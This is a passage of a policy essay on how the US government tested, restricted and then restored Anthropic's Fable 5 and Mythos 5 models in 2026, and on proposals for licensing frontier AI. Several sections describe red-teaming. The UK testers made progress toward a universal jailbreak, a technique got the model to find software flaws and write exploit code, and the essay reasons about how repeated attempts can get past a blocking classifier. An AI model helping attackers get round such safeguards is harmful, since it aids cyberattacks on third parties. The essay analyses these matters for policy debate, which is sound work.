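Even the developers who take part have no public standard to plan around. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified threshold with the European Union's published criteria. In August, Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House would share the details of the process only with a select group of companies. Some test questions are kept secret with good reason, because a developer could train a model to answer them and a criminal might learn from them. This doesn't justify keeping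 the level of acceptable risk secret. Examination boards publish the syllabus and the pass mark without revealing the questions.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

The Trump administration used export law to require a licence for two models already on sale, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. It said that its own staff, the US and British governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the release, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks.

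The British testers were less reassuring about the model's safety. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote on the day of the release that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours they had obtained malicious answers to single questions, and after two more days of testing they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps with software tools. Their account and the more reassuring one can both be true, since the team reported progress towards a universal jailbreak rather than a complete one.

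On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter and cited laws on technology that could serve an adversary's military intelligence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

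#### Anthropic's account

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every company would stop almost all new releases, because no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks.

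It later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit.

This argument resembles the comparison with an earlier device in a 510(k) review. If Fable gives criminals no new abilities, removing it protects nobody. The argument has the same weakness as a 510(k) review, because no regulator had shown the earlier models to be safe. It also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, and Anthropic did the testing itself. But others can check the evidence, since most of the other models are publicly available.

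#### The government's account

Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the issue with the White House. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI carries out such assessments. He also said other departments had not formally reviewed the order because the law does not require it for this kind of letter.

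On 26 June the department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had decided suitable safeguards were in place. In his letter he mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what that involved. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong people, and the models returned to service the next day.

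In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. Anthropic replies that any answer that gets through may lack the detail an attacker needs. It also monitors use to catch repeated attempts.

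#### The critics' account

Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what standards and evidence the department had used, whether it had tested other companies' models in the same way, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what the company would have to show to regain permission. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

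The critics have the stronger case on procedure, whatever the classified evidence may show about the risk. Approval requires both testing and the power to refuse based on the results, but the US government did not combine the two in June 2026. The executive order offered tests but no power to refuse, and the export controls let the government refuse without a published test. So Anthropic could not know beforehand what would satisfy the Commerce Department, and its competitors could learn little from how it eventually did.

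Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review, Kessler testified that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. A developer that expects an export order if it declines the review may not regard the review as voluntary. Washington also put pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

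Anthropic drew the conclusion that the industry needs a shared way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four parts:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find the technique

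By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. A scale like this could give regulators and developers a common language, and experts could test whether independent reviewers give the same jailbreak similar scores. The regulator would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a product, and it would be unwise to leave that decision to the companies that sell the products.

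### What the proposals would require, and who could refuse

Several proposals would give a government legal power to stop a release. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, favours requiring approval, as for medicines. Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill in October 2026. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model that it finds to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control.

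Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, used similar figures in a discussion draft in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would apply to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Licensed auditors would inspect them every six months, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the draft's safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the emergency powers in this bill and two others, which the table compares with Hinton's and Anthropic's proposals.

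| Proposal | Developer's duty | Who could stop a model, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-style approval | Show that the model is safe before release | A regulator, if the evidence is inadequate |
| Anthropic's draft | Test models, publish findings and admit outside evaluators | The federal government, if it finds an imminent risk above the thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act | Report incidents, assess safety and undergo audits | The Commerce Secretary, if a model presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" |
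| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the technical ability to shut systems down | The Homeland Security Secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists | Congress itself, by banning the release of superintelligence |

The most important difference between these proposals is how they treat unclear evidence. Drug-style approval requires the developer to persuade the regulator, so an unclear result keeps the model off the market. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act let the developer release the model despite an unclear result, because the government must find an imminent danger to block it. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured ability was anywhere between 11 and more than 270 hours, so the choice between these rules could have mattered more than any of the testers' findings.

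"Imminent" is also a hard standard to meet. Suppose officials think a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people over the next two years. The expected number of deaths is 100, twice the figure in Anthropic's draft, but a court might well doubt that a 1% chance over two years is an imminent risk. Waiting until a risk is imminent may leave a government only days to act, but letting it block any model by imagining a remote disaster would give it almost unlimited discretion.

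A combined rule would avoid some of these problems. Developers would have to provide specified evidence on a few severe harms, and could not release a model until an outside tester confirmed that the evidence was complete. The government would then have a fixed period to block the release, and would have to publish its reasons and allow an appeal. American drug law had a similar deadline before 1962. The rule would also give the regulator experience before anyone tried to build a full approval system.

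None of the American proposals had become law by the end of November. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would create a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump can veto their bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to require companies to disclose more about AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

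### The case against licensing

#### Capture

One objection is that established companies would use a licence to keep out competitors. They can afford lawyers, auditors and months of testing, and several have asked for regulation. In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licensing would concentrate the market and make society less resilient. Carpenter and Ezell's account of drug regulation gives this concern some support. A company with a good reputation at the agency, which a newcomer lacks, can win approval sooner and more often.

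A revenue threshold like the one in the June draft would exempt most small companies, even if their models were very dangerous. A threshold based on a model's abilities would be better once testers can measure them reliably. Regulators could further reduce the cost of entry by using fees from large developers to pay for tests of small developers' models.

Companies can also use their influence to weaken regulation. Trump postponed a broader version of his June order on the day he was due to sign it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Not requiring a licence therefore doesn't prevent capture. Influence is easiest to exercise in private, so a regulator that published its criteria and reasons and used outside testers would be harder to capture than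 officials who negotiate over each model by letter.

#### Speech

Another objection is that requiring a licence to release software amounts to requiring a licence to speak. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, but US export rules required him to get a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, because the government had relaxed the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. The Fable order is a close parallel, since it also involves export licences for software that can cause harm.

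Programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody reads a model's billions of parameters for that purpose, so the comparison between the two is inexact. A limit on a model's ability to attack computers also restricts what the model does more than what it expresses. The free-speech objection is more persuasive if officials can refuse a model because they dislike its answers about politics, and it weakens as the grounds for refusal narrow.

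In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and that a court must decide promptly. If judges applied the same rule to AI models, drug-style approval would be hard to defend, because it places the burden of proof on the developer. A power to block a release within a fixed period, on stated evidence and with quick access to a court, would be much easier to defend, but the Fable order met none of these conditions.

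#### Delay

A third objection is that requiring approval would deprive people of useful tools while officials deliberate. Axios reported that the loss of Mythos 5 had weakened the cyber defences of America's allies. The FDA's target for a standard drug review is ten months, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model under review. As with self-driving cars, a regulator should count the harm done by waiting.

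The answer depends on how long the review takes and how the developer plans to release the model. If a developer releases a new model every six months, a 30-day review would delay each release by at most a sixth of that interval, and by less if testing starts during training. Trusted defenders could use the model during the review, as the June order envisages, to repair flaws before criminals have the same tool. This arrangement helps only if 30 days is long enough to find serious problems, and METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol suggest it may not be.

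Mistakes are also harder to undo with some kinds of release than with others. The government reversed its order on Fable 5 in less than three weeks, and a developer that has approved its own hosted model too early can switch it off in an evening. But nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. There is a good case for a short review with a firm deadline for hosted models, and a longer one before a developer publishes the parameters of a model with dangerous abilities.
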